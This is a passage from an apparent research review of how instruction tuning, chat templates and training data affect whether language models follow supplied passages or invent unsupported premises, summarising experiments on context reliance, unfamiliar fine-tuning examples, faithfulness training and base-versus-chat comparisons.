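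Comparisons of released models also give mixed results. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) found that chat models rejected a false one-sentence claim far more often than their base models did, but the gap nearly vanished when the same claim appeared in a coherent passage. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that base models generally follow contradictory text at least as often as chat models do, though Qwen3-8B is an exception. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) finds that the direction of the effect varies by model family.

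A later training experiment ended with much higher context reliance. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and their tests included conflict questions from Goyal and colleagues. The model followed the passage about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. They saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps during supervised fine-tuning, so they could have missed an early peak, but the model did not return to relying on its memory as Llama 2 did. The difference in either the model or the training data could explain this.

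As supervised fine-tuning went on in that experiment, the model became more likely to follow passages that were fluent and shared words with the question, but its accuracy did not improve. Wangsajaya and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to treat readability as a sign that a passage was worth using. A model's overall reliance on context can therefore stay steady while it increasingly ignores awkwardly written sources.

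### Explanations that did not fit

Goyal and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the fall in context reliance, mostly with Llama 2 and Alpaca. Overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely, doesn't fit the results because it usually appears late in training, while context reliance often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data. General forgetting doesn't fit either, because the benchmark average was still rising.

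The shift towards memory extended to facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. About 5% of Alpaca's examples name a country or a capital city, and these might have taught the model the facts that the test passages contradict. The researchers removed those examples and tested the model on passages with false capitals, such as Lyon for France. Context reliance still rose and then fell.

The fall also occurred when the researchers trained only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca's examples that come with a passage, so a shortage of such examples was probably not the cause. It occurred too with SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word. Adding "Answer the question based on the input context only" to the test prompt did not prevent it. Full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights, did not prevent it either. Most of the other runs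 used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

### Passages the model does not need

The remaining explanation concerns training examples whose passage adds nothing to what the model has already learned. Suppose one passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin and another says the same of Einstein, and each example asks which instrument the person played. The model needs the passage to answer the question about Emmy, who did not appear in its earlier training, but it has already learned that Einstein played the violin and can answer without the passage. Goyal and colleagues call the Emmy example context-critical and the Einstein example non-context-critical.

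The supplied text can also become redundant partway through an answer. Suppose the instruction is to list a country's five leading goalscorers, and the supplied text names the country. After seeing the first player's name in training, the model can infer the country and predict the other four names from memory. Long training answers may contain many words that the model can predict without the supplied text, which would link answer length to reliance on memory, but the experiments did not vary length.

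To test the explanation, the researchers measured how well the base model could predict each answer without the passage. They then discarded the quarter of Alpaca's examples with the most predictable answers. When they trained on the rest, context reliance barely dropped after its early rise. The same filter removed the drop on SQuAD altogether.

Removing redundant passages largely prevented the fall, which is the best evidence in the work that they cause it. But the discarded answers may have differed in other ways, such as by being more formulaic. Training on the filtered Alpaca data also produced lower benchmark scores than training on the full set.

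### Why the fall comes later

If redundant passages push a model towards its memory, it isn't obvious why context reliance rises first. Goyal and colleagues explain this using a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input has three tokens: a context c, a subject s and a relation r, such as [Bangkok, Thailand, capital]. When a context is present, it is always the correct answer.

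The model scores every possible answer by adding up the support that each token gives it:

score = a_c · v(c) + a_s · v(s) + a_r · v(r)

Here v(c) is the support that the context token gives to each answer, and a_c is the model's attention to that token. The other terms are defined the same way. For a fact the model learned in pretraining, the subject token strongly supports the correct answer, at first more strongly than the context does. For an unfamiliar subject, v(s) favours no answer, so only the context helps.

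Suppose training can change the attention but not the support. Each example shifts attention towards whichever token better supports its answer. The shift is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives the correct answer, so examples the model gets wrong have the largest effect. The numbers below are invented to show this effect and assume equal numbers of Emmy and Einstein examples.

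| Point in training | p for Emmy | Pull towards passage | p for Einstein | Pull towards memory | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 towards passage |
| Later | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.13 towards memory |

At the start of training, the model does badly on the Emmy examples and well on the Einstein examples, so the Emmy examples affect training most and attention moves to the passage. Once the model has learned to answer the Emmy examples, they have almost no effect. By then it does slightly worse on the Einstein examples, because attention has moved away from the token that best supported the answer. The Einstein examples now affect training most, and the model can improve on them by moving some attention back to the subject.

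Goyal and colleagues prove this reversal for two training steps, assuming a suitable learning rate and at least as many context-critical examples as redundant ones. For a test question whose context contradicts the memorized fact, they define M as the probability of the context's answer divided by the combined probability of that answer and the memorized one. M rises in the first step and falls in the second. The theorem does not establish that M ends below its starting value, which is consistent with Llama 2's rise from 30% to 60% and subsequent fall to 35%.

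Two further results suggest how ordinary fine-tuning could strengthen the effect. Questions that ask for a known fact without supplying a passage add to the pull towards the subject. And when training can also change the support that tokens give, the model starts to memorize the context-critical examples. After enough exposure to Emmy and her violin, it can answer without the passage, so the example no longer teaches it to read the passage.

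A proof about two training steps of a one-layer model can't establish what happens over hundreds of steps in a model with seven billion parameters. But the researchers found that Llama 2's average attention to the passage rose and then fell during training on Alpaca. They make no causal claim about this, because information from the passage spreads to other tokens as it moves through the layers of a deep network.

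### Attempts to prevent the fall

Filtering out redundant examples works only if the developer can separate each passage from its question, which isn't possible with many instruction datasets. Goyal and colleagues tried two alternatives.

The first was to add training examples in which the passage contradicts a known fact and the correct answer follows the passage. For example, if the passage gives Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand, training penalizes the model for answering from memory. When the added examples equaled 10% of Alpaca's size, context reliance improved notably on the altered biographies, which resemble those examples, but not on the altered sayings. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 76% to 62%. In a TULU run where the added examples made up only 1%, context reliance on the biographies improved very little and SQuAD accuracy did not change significantly.

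The second method was to train only the weights that control attention, and not those that store more of the facts. This improved reliance on the context for the ChatGPT passages but not for the biographies or the sayings, and it could lower benchmark scores. Neither method worked for all three kinds of conflict.

Other experiments support the broader claim that the mix of training data affects which text a model draws on for its answers. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same base models on instruction data with the relevant passages included or left out. They then gave both versions questions with a passage and recorded which part of the input received the most attention as each token was generated. In the models trained without passages, the model's own answer received the most attention for 51.1% of tokens and the passage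 for 23.6%. In those trained with passages, the figures were 31.7% and 60.6%. The lack of passages in Wu and colleagues' conversational data may help explain why faithfulness fell after training on that data, even in short answers.

This result may be compatible with the account of redundant passages, even though the training passages that Lee and colleagues used mostly agreed with what the models already knew. The two experiments make different comparisons. Training on redundant passages may reduce context reliance from its peak and still leave it higher than it would be after training without passages.

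Training on passages unrelated to the task can also teach a model to ignore its input. *Contrast Matters* (2026) finds that a model trained with randomly chosen examples in its prompt comes to rely almost entirely on its weights. Training on relevant passages can instead make a model depend on them too much. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) finds that models trained this way did worse when the passage was missing or misleading.

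### The chat template and the user's text

Wang and colleagues studied a more basic failure, in which the model misses a sentence in the supplied text even though it does not conflict with what the model learned in training. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that the sentence answers. Their hidden sentence recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The score is the share of the sentence's keywords that appear in the model's output, averaged over 400 combinations of text length and position. The test suits comparisons with base models because it requires little ability to follow instructions. In the main comparison, they also supplied the opening words of the answer, so a base model only had to continue them.

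The researchers tested eight matched pairs of open base and chat models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In six pairs, the chat model with its template scored lower than its base model. All eight chat models scored higher without the template. In the pair with the largest drop, the base model found 100% of the keywords, while the chat model found 99.3% without the template and 84.7% with it. One chat model beat its base model by almost nine percentage points even with the template.

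Fine-tuning had therefore left most of the model's ability to find the sentence intact, because the model found it with the same weights once the role markers were removed. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning teaches the model to rely less on text marked as the user's and more on text marked as the assistant's. In conversational training data, many requests are short and the model can answer them from what it learned in pretraining. The 2025 version of their work traces the bias to such examples, in which the answer hardly depends on what the user wrote.

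To look for the bias, the researchers measured attention just before the model produced its first new word. They added up the attention to the user's text and to the assistant's text, which at that point consisted of the supplied opening words. They left out the template markers and rescaled the rest so that attention to the markers would not distort the comparison. They took the measurement in a middle layer, from the head that attended most to the user's text when there was no template.

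With the template on, attention to the user's text fell and attention to the assistant's text rose in every model examined, including models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Those Llama and Gemma models made no errors on texts of the lengths used for this measurement, so a shift in attention is evidently not enough to make a model miss the sentence.

The researchers also scaled down selected heads' attention to everything except the user's text. This raised the score of Llama-2-13B-Chat from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% when they removed the template. The intervention recovered a little under half of the loss, but this may overstate its benefit because they chose its strength using the same test. The model's score on DROP, a set of reading questions that require counting and arithmetic, fell slightly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not fully explain the bias.

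### Marking the examples that depend on the user's text

Wang and colleagues' remedy was to mark, during fine-tuning, the examples that depend on what the user wrote. They first fine-tuned a small model, TinyLlama, in the ordinary way and used it to score every training example. The score is the average attention from the answer's tokens to the user's messages, again taken from the head that attends to them most. If the score exceeded 0.6, they added an indicator token to the user's message. Only 10% of the instructions in the ShareGPT dataset scored above 0.6, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM.

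They then fine-tuned new models on the marked data. After training, a user who wants an answer based on a supplied text can add the same indicator to the prompt. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, with ordinary fine-tuning first and the indicator second. MT-Bench tests general helpfulness, with GPT-4 grading the answers out of 10.

| Fine-tuning data | Keywords found | SQuAD answers correct | MT-Bench |
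|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 33.8% → 70.1% | 76.8% → 79.1% | 6.49 → 5.74 |
| UltraChat | 98.5% → 97.3% | 83.8% → 85.8% | 5.71 → 5.81 |
| WizardLM | 73.8% → 92.5% | 82.9% → 83.1% | 5.78 → 6.23 |

The method helped most where ordinary fine-tuning had done badly on the hidden-sentence test. SQuAD scores rose by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points in all nine combinations of three base models and three datasets. DROP scores changed little, with some rising and others falling. The indicator can also lower performance, as it did by a large margin on MT-Bench after training on ShareGPT. This may be because the model also learns other features of the marked examples, such as their style, which the researchers raise as a general limitation. That risk is greatest when the marked examples are few and unusual.

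### Predictions for invented premises

Both accounts start from training examples that a model can answer without the supplied text, but they differ in what the model learns from those examples. Goyal and colleagues argue that it learns to favour stored facts over a passage. Wang and colleagues argue that it learns to give less weight to whatever the template marks as the user's, an effect that largely disappears when the markers are removed.

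Goyal and colleagues applied an instruction template in their conflict tests, so the template may have caused part of the fall they measured in reliance on the supplied text. Testing the same checkpoints without the template would show how much. Whether or not the template contributed, there is reason to expect that the fall is reversible. Pandere and colleagues found that largely the same attention heads determine whether base and chat models answer from the passage or from memory, and that tuning mainly changes how strongly each head influences the answer.

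If stored facts cause invented premises, these should be most common when the passage concerns something the model learned about in pretraining. A model asked about a famous hospital might justify its answer with visiting hours it learned then. This explains Maria's 9:15 appointment much less well, because no model has stored facts about Maria. The explanation could still apply if general expectations, such as that people waiting at a clinic usually have appointments, compete with a passage as specific facts do, but the conflict tests covered only specific facts and familiar sayings.

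A bias against the user's text could affect any subject, familiar or not. A model that gives the passage too little weight might overlook that Maria left at 8:50. If it has already written that she did not see a doctor, it might then base a reason on that sentence instead of the passage. If this bias leads to invented premises, the same chat model should invent fewer of them when it receives the passage without the template, or with the indicator that Wang and colleagues added.

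Neither group tested these predictions, because both measured whether a model used the text, not what it made up. A model that answers "Kabul" in the Herat test has ignored the passage, but it has stated a true fact rather than invented one. On the hidden-sentence test, a model gets no credit for replying that it can't find the answer, though it hasn't invented anything either.

In the abstract of the 2025 version, Goyal and colleagues connect the failure to hallucinations in which a model inserts "outdated or unwarranted facts", but only as motivation for the work. Measuring the connection would require asking the model for its reasons at each checkpoint and comparing every reason with the passage.

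## Where invented content comes from, and training that reduces it

When a model departs from the supplied text on a familiar subject, it can use a fact learned in pretraining, such as "Kabul", but Maria's 9:15 appointment must come from somewhere else. One possible source is the fine-tuning data, which gives the model phrases to copy and examples of what an answer should look like.

### Phrases copied from the tuning data

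In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues fine-tuned base models, mainly from the Llama 2 family, on public instruction datasets. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a few added weights. For each token in a tuned model's answer, they checked how highly the base model ranked it. After LoRA training, the base model would generally have chosen the same tokens, and most exceptions came near the start of a sentence. Full fine-tuning changed tokens throughout the answer.

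Four experts then marked phrases in the answers that were false or unhelpful. About 72% of the phrases appeared word for word in the fine-tuning data. The experts read the matching training examples and judged whether each phrase had come from them. After full fine-tuning, they traced 87% of 1,000 phrases to the training data, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases after LoRA. The source was often an example about a similar concept. When the researchers asked for the largest and shortest words in English, parts of one model's answer came from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

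These figures probably overstate the copying of false statements. Some of the marked phrases were true but useless, such as when a model explained where to see the northern lights instead of what causes them. Common phrases will also turn up by chance in a dataset with thousands of answers. Automatic checks gave weaker support than the experts did, with keywords from the faulty answers matching the supposed source only 61.6% of the time. The most convincing test would be to delete the suspected sources, retrain the model and see whether the phrases disappear.

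Ghosh and colleagues also ran one of the few comparisons that train a base model on more and less thorough answers. They had GPT-4 shorten the answers in LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples with long, expert answers. Llama 2 7B hallucinated less after training on the shortened answers than on the originals, and its responses scored higher for factuality and helpfulness but lower for depth. However, shortening an answer also removes facts that the model may not know, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of unfamiliar content.

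### Guessing on unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why unfamiliar content might matter. Suppose a training example asks for a biography of someone the base model knows nothing about. The model can't work out the details from the name, but it can reduce its training loss by learning what such answers usually look like. The best it can do is a "blind guess" that is the same for every unfamiliar question:

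P_unf = the P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here P is a distribution over possible answers, L is the training loss, and sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i. In supervised fine-tuning, P_unf is the mix of answers found in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a tuned model would default to this mix whenever it was given an unfamiliar question.

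They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were always B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

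Admissions of ignorance also depended on which training questions were labelled "I don't know". A model trained to give the true answer to every trivia question made more errors as questions became less familiar. When the researchers changed the target answer for unfamiliar questions to "I don't know", the model increasingly said that instead of giving a wrong answer. They then gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to questions chosen at random, and the model's use of the phrase no longer depended on whether it knew the answer.

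In reinforcement learning, whether a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer depends on the reward. Kang and colleagues gave models +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random choice among four options earns 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average. Guessing is better if declining to answer also scores −3, but if declining scores 0, it is better than any guess with less than a 60% chance of being right. The trained models guessed under the first scheme and declined under the second. The usual RLVR reward resembles the first scheme, because declining never earns more than a guess.

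They also trained models to write biographies and plot summaries, using a reward model designed not to overrate claims it couldn't assess. These models made far fewer false claims than models that had only supervised fine-tuning, and at least as many true ones. For example, a model with only supervised fine-tuning described *Sam and Friends* as being about a yellow dog that lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

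All of these experiments used LoRA, which complicates Ghosh and colleagues' comparison. LoRA may prevent a model from copying particular phrases, but it evidently doesn't stop the model from learning what kind of answer to give when it lacks the information.

### Later tests of unfamiliar facts

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed unfamiliar claims from real instruction data. They split each training answer into claims and asked the base model five questions about each claim, sampling two responses to each question. They kept a claim if at least two questions drew a supporting response and no more than two drew a contradicting one. Another model then rewrote the answer without the rejected claims.

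After Qwen3-4B-Base was fine-tuned on these answers, 56.2% of the claims in its biographies were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it declined to write about 252 of the 500 people, up from 4, and its total number of supported claims fell by about half. Much of the improvement therefore came from skipping people it had little information about.

A second experiment helps separate the effects of familiarity and length. Becker and colleagues built three versions of the training data with the same prompts and 302 refusals, varying only the share of factual claims already familiar to the base model.

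| Known claims in training answers | Claims per training answer | Supported claims in biographies | Refusals out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 39.1% | 4 |

The training answers with the most claims produced the most accurate model, so training on detailed answers doesn't have to increase errors if the details are already familiar to the model. The refusals also fit Kang and colleagues' account. All three versions of the training data contained the same number of refusals, but only the first had no unfamiliar facts in its other answers. The other two also included confident answers containing unfamiliar facts, and the models trained on them rarely refused.

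Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that training on new facts can also make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. They fine-tuned models on 8,000 familiar and 8,000 unfamiliar facts, then tested them on other facts that the base models had reliably known. Accuracy first rose to 93%, then dropped by about 15 percentage points as the models learned the unfamiliar facts. Accuracy did not drop this way when they trained only on familiar facts, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

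The damage depended on how closely the new facts resembled old ones. Teaching a model a million facts about invented places with realistic names, such as Bergadena, reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points. When the invented places had random identifiers for names, accuracy fell by no more than 4 points. Both datasets trained the model to answer questions about places that weren't in its earlier training data, so a general tendency to answer can't explain the difference. This doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, who studied questions the base model could never answer, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly.

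Penalizing the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier version of itself cut the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. LoRA left accuracy close to that of standard fine-tuning. On the Alpaca instructions, standard fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by 2.6 points, while fine-tuning with the penalty raised it by 3.1 and produced a model that followed instructions just as well.

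*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that training on unfamiliar facts also increased errors on unrelated question-answering tasks, especially when every example of a given type of knowledge was new to the model.

### From false facts to invented premises

These experiments mostly tested facts that models had to recall without a passage, and some of the findings apply to invented premises more than others. Damage to existing knowledge is the least relevant finding, because it can only affect subjects the model already knew about.

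Copying is more plausible, since a fine-tuning dataset might well contain an answer in which someone leaves because of an appointment or a job, and a model could reuse that explanation for Maria. More generally, Kang and colleagues' account suggests that if the training answers routinely give reasons found neither in the prompt nor in the model's knowledge, the model may learn to supply a plausible reason whenever the text gives none. Replacing those reasons with "the passage doesn't say why" should then reduce invented premises.

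None of these studies tested that directly. The nearest evidence, cited by Becker and colleagues, comes from Thulke and colleagues (2025), who removed training examples whose answers were unfaithful to the retrieved documents. The resulting model was more faithful when it answered from documents. This supports the general idea, although faithfulness covers more than the reasons a model gives.

### Training on grounded answers

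If training data can make a model less faithful to the supplied text, different data should be able to make it more faithful. In the first half of Wu and colleagues' experiment in *Dancing in Chains*, conversational training reduced the faithfulness of a model that had learned to answer from supplied text. The model's score for matching the reference answers fell only from 0.34 to 0.32, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the loss.

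In the other half, Wu and colleagues started with Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and trained it to answer from supplied passages. It became much more faithful, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers might have caused the drop, since GPT-4 graded the answers and tends to prefer longer ones. When the researchers compared only answers whose length had hardly changed, the score still fell by 22.0%, compared with 36.8% without that restriction. Length may explain much of the loss, but not all of it.

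They then looked for training that would preserve both abilities. The simplest option was to mix the two kinds of data. They also sampled several answers to each prompt from the mixed model, varying the randomness of the sampling, and scored every answer as

score = task performance + 2 × (instruction following or faithfulness)

The last term depended on the type of prompt. They fine-tuned the model again on the highest-scoring answers. The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 1. The last row is for the version that used more samples and kept only 2,000 answers.

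| Training applied to Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness of summaries and full-sentence answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Grounded data only | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds, mixed | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both kinds, then selected answers | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Mixing the data recovered most of the lost instruction-following ability and barely reduced faithfulness. The conflict between the two abilities seems to come mostly from training on one kind of data without the other. The further improvement from selecting answers is less certain, because the researchers used the same kinds of automatic scores to select the answers and to test the final model. The faithfulness score also favours copying, since a sentence copied from the passage always agrees with it. But the gains extended to datasets that weren't used in training.

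### Rewarding answers that follow the passage

Preference tuning can target the problem more directly. For *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built pairs of answers to questions about passages with altered facts. In one passage, the footballer Bobby Moore is an American and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić. The question is who leads the country of which Moore is a citizen. The preferred answer uses the passage to reach Komšić, and the rejected one uses real facts to reach Charles III. Both answers give reasons, so the training rewards taking reasons from the passage as well as reaching the right conclusion.

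The researchers applied DPO to four chat models. For comparison, they also used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone. The table shows how often each model followed a passage with one altered fact.

| Chat model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
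| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

The relative gain, averaged over three types of question, ranged from 35% for Llama 2 to 280% for Qwen2, which had the most room to improve. On multi-step questions involving several altered facts, the models still followed the passage only about half the time after DPO. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that supplies no passage, changed by about two points at most, so the models could learn to follow a false passage without becoming noticeably less truthful elsewhere.

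Bi and colleagues conclude that a model needs to be trained on the rejected answer as well as the preferred one. But the tiny effect of supervised fine-tuning is surprising, because Goyal and colleagues got a notable improvement, at least on similar test passages, by adding contradictory passages to ordinary fine-tuning data. The supervised run's settings may have been too weak for a fair comparison.

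The experiment shows that preference tuning can make a chat model follow its source much more closely. Like the other conflict tests, it doesn't show whether the model would stop inventing things when the source lacks the relevant information, because every passage in the training pairs contained an answer and the scoring covered only the conclusion.

Later work uses different sources of training data. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) produces the unfaithful answers by switching off attention heads that a model uses to retrieve information from its input. Training a model against its own errors of this kind worked better than training it against answers with swapped names or relationships, or against another model's errors. Zahraei and colleagues instead rebuilt preference data for faithfulness, using 1,119 pairs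 in the run they report.

Others have put faithfulness into the reward for reinforcement learning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) rewards several aspects of faithfulness in models that search for information before answering. Faithfulness improved, and accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks stayed about the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) adds a reward based on asking whether the context supports the answer, "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". A model trained with this added reward was more likely to follow counterfactual passages from a benchmark it hadn't trained on than one rewarded for accuracy alone, but it was slightly less accurate on the training tasks.

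### Faithful answers that ignore the user

Training for faithfulness can also go wrong. Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024), in *CHARP*, studied models trained on FaithDial, a set of conversations in which people had rewritten the replies to remove anything the supplied facts didn't support. They suspected that the models had learned to repeat those facts and disregard the conversation.

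Their test adds an irrelevant fact to the relevant one. In one example, the user wonders where else their sister, a baker in France, could work. The supplied text says that France has 34,000 bakeries and Germany about 10,000. A good reply suggests Germany. In the easy version, the user's last message mentions France, while in the hard version the model has to find that detail earlier in the conversation.

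Human annotators compared Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on FaithDial with the same model given only three examples in its prompt, and with Mixtral, a larger model also given three examples. Each cell in the table gives the easy version first, then the hard version. The table omits two less common types of error.

| Reply | Llama 2, tuned on FaithDial | Llama 2, three examples | Mixtral, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
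| Answers properly | 36%, 27% | 26%, 13% | 71%, 64% |
| Answers but adds information from elsewhere | 0%, 0% | 34%, 37% | 18%, 14% |
| Repeats everything, including the irrelevant fact | 32%, 35% | 12%, 9% | 4%, 7% |
| Repeats only an irrelevant fact | 20%, 19% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 2% |
| Severe hallucination or other error | 1%, 1% | 21%, 32% | 2%, 4% |

Training on FaithDial eliminated added information and nearly eliminated severe hallucinations. These categories are the most likely to include invented premises, so the result is strong evidence that training on dialogue doesn't have to encourage such premises. But about half of the tuned model's replies repeated an irrelevant fact, even when the user's last message was enough to rule it out. Mixtral answered far more questions properly without FaithDial training, although it still added outside information to more than a tenth of its replies.

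FaithDial's automatic hallucination measure did not detect the problem. It flagged 16.0% of the correct, human-written replies as hallucinations, but only 0.6% of one tuned model's replies on the hard version. The reply "She could try moving to Germany" responds to the user but goes slightly beyond the supplied text, so a detector that compares it only with that text may flag it. Ghaddar and colleagues show that a model can get an almost perfect faithfulness score by paraphrasing its source without ever answering the question. Anyone claiming that a tuned model invents less therefore also needs to check whether its answers are still useful.

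### What the dialogue data rewards

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, built that kind of check into their benchmark by pairing each question with two nearly identical passages, one containing the answer and one altered to remove it. A faithful model should answer from the first and decline to answer from the second. Most of the 39 models they tested erred towards answering. Some of those answers were correct but recalled from memory, so they were ungrounded but not made up.

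Averaged over four sets of questions, Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning switched on answered 56.6% of the time when the passage was insufficient to answer the question, and refused only 2.1% of the time when it was sufficient. With reasoning off, it answered 27.9% of the insufficient cases. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct leaned toward refusing, answering 12.2% of the insufficient cases but refusing 48.4% of the sufficient ones. All of these models had been post-trained, so post-training alone doesn't determine how often a model answers without evidence.

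Zhang and colleagues then varied the training data. Adding examples with answers made models better at answering but also more likely to fabricate, while adding examples of declining to answer had the reverse effect. Both kinds of example also had to come from the same source, because otherwise a model can learn to tell them apart by dataset instead of checking whether the passage contains an answer.

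These experiments suggest that the content of the training data matters much more than whether it is dialogue. Training on conversational data without supplied passages reduced faithfulness in Wu and colleagues' experiment, while training on FaithDial's conversations removed almost all added information. When Wu and colleagues mixed conversational and grounded data, faithfulness was only 0.02 lower than with grounded data alone. This suggests that any harm from dialogue tuning itself is small, at least on their measure and with a 7-billion-parameter model.

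The dialogue format could still have an effect of its own, as Wang and colleagues' results with the chat template suggest. To measure it, researchers could fine-tune one base model twice on the same passages and answers, once as labelled conversations and once as plain documents. If the conversational version invented more premises, the content of the answers could not be the reason. None of these experiments included that comparison, and most didn't count invented reasons separately from other unsupported statements.

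## Base and chat versions compared on supplied text

Developers often release both a base model and its chat version, so researchers can compare the two on the same passages without training anything. The comparison shows the combined effect of full post-training, which most of the fine-tuning experiments did not include. It is less controlled than those experiments because each developer used different data, and the two models in a pair often need different prompts to do the same task.

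### Why matched pairs are hard to compare

A base model's output may not be an attempt at a correct answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that a wrong answer can be a likely continuation of a text. A textbook might print a multiple-choice question, give the answer as C, and then explain why C is a common mistake. A base model trained on such pages could do the same. If the researchers' software reads only the letter, it records an error that the full output would have corrected.

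To illustrate the problem, Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and 7,600 more in which the second sentence was "Sam made dinner." The conclusion "Sam made dinner" follows from the first kind of prompt. "Ann had lunch" does not follow from the second, because Sam might have made dinner anyway. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds with these conclusions. Chan and colleagues attribute this to a verbal habit of finishing with whichever clause the prompt has not yet repeated, which gives a valid conclusion only for the first kind.

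They tested no chat models, so the experiment doesn't establish whether post-training removes the behavior. Their argument is also mainly about what a base model's mistakes reveal about its reasoning. An unsupported "Ann had lunch" misleads readers whatever produced it, so a base model's invented premises are still worth counting.

Researchers usually get a base model to perform a task by putting worked examples in the prompt, whereas a chat model may need only an instruction. These examples can affect what the model says as well as how it formats the answer. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), models were asked to list four properties of a concept. With one example in the prompt, more than half of the base models' outputs were unusable, so the researchers gave three. When they chose the two extra examples to emphasize one kind of property, the base models' answers shifted towards it by about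 6 to 8 percentage points and the chat models' answers by 3 to 4. In a test of invented premises, even one example that gives a reason not supported by its passage might affect the base model more than the chat model.

The chat template also complicates comparisons between base and chat models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured how often a matched pair used certain reflective words. Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when the prompt included the template, so the study used plain prompts for it and kept the template for the chat version. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the chat model's outputs and in fewer than 9% of the base model's, but this comparison can't separate the effect of post-training from that of the template. Removing the template from both prompts doesn't fully solve the problem, because the chat model then runs in a format its developers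 did not intend, and the template by itself can change how well a chat model finds a sentence in the supplied text.

Like Olmo 3, other base models were trained on assistant-like text before post-training. Qwen2's developers used earlier Qwen models to write part of its pretraining data and also included instruction data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cautions that the pretraining data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have included other models' outputs, and treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as a cleaner example. Chan and colleagues accept that the boundary is blurred, but argue that pretraining data still contains faulty answers that nobody set out to remove, while developers choose post-training examples because the answers are good.

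A base model and its chat version may not be equally good at the task. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that with no text added to the prompt, Gemma-2-9B correctly answered 57.0% of a set of short factual questions and its chat version answered 80.8%. If a misleading passage then lowers both scores, the size of each drop depends partly on the model's original score.

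### Answering from retrieved passages

The largest of these comparisons to use real passages found that base models were more accurate than their chat versions. Cuconasu and colleagues tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B. For each of 2,889 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 11,313 from TriviaQA, a search program retrieved between one and ten 100-word Wikipedia passages. The researchers prompted the model to extract the answer from one of the passages, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contained it. They counted an output as correct if it included an accepted answer.

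Without the chat template, the base model's average score across the different numbers of passages was higher than the chat version's in seven of the eight comparisons. The base version of Llama 2 scored 9.2 percentage points higher on Natural Questions and 17.9 higher on TriviaQA. The exception was Mistral on Natural Questions, where the chat version scored 2.5 points higher.

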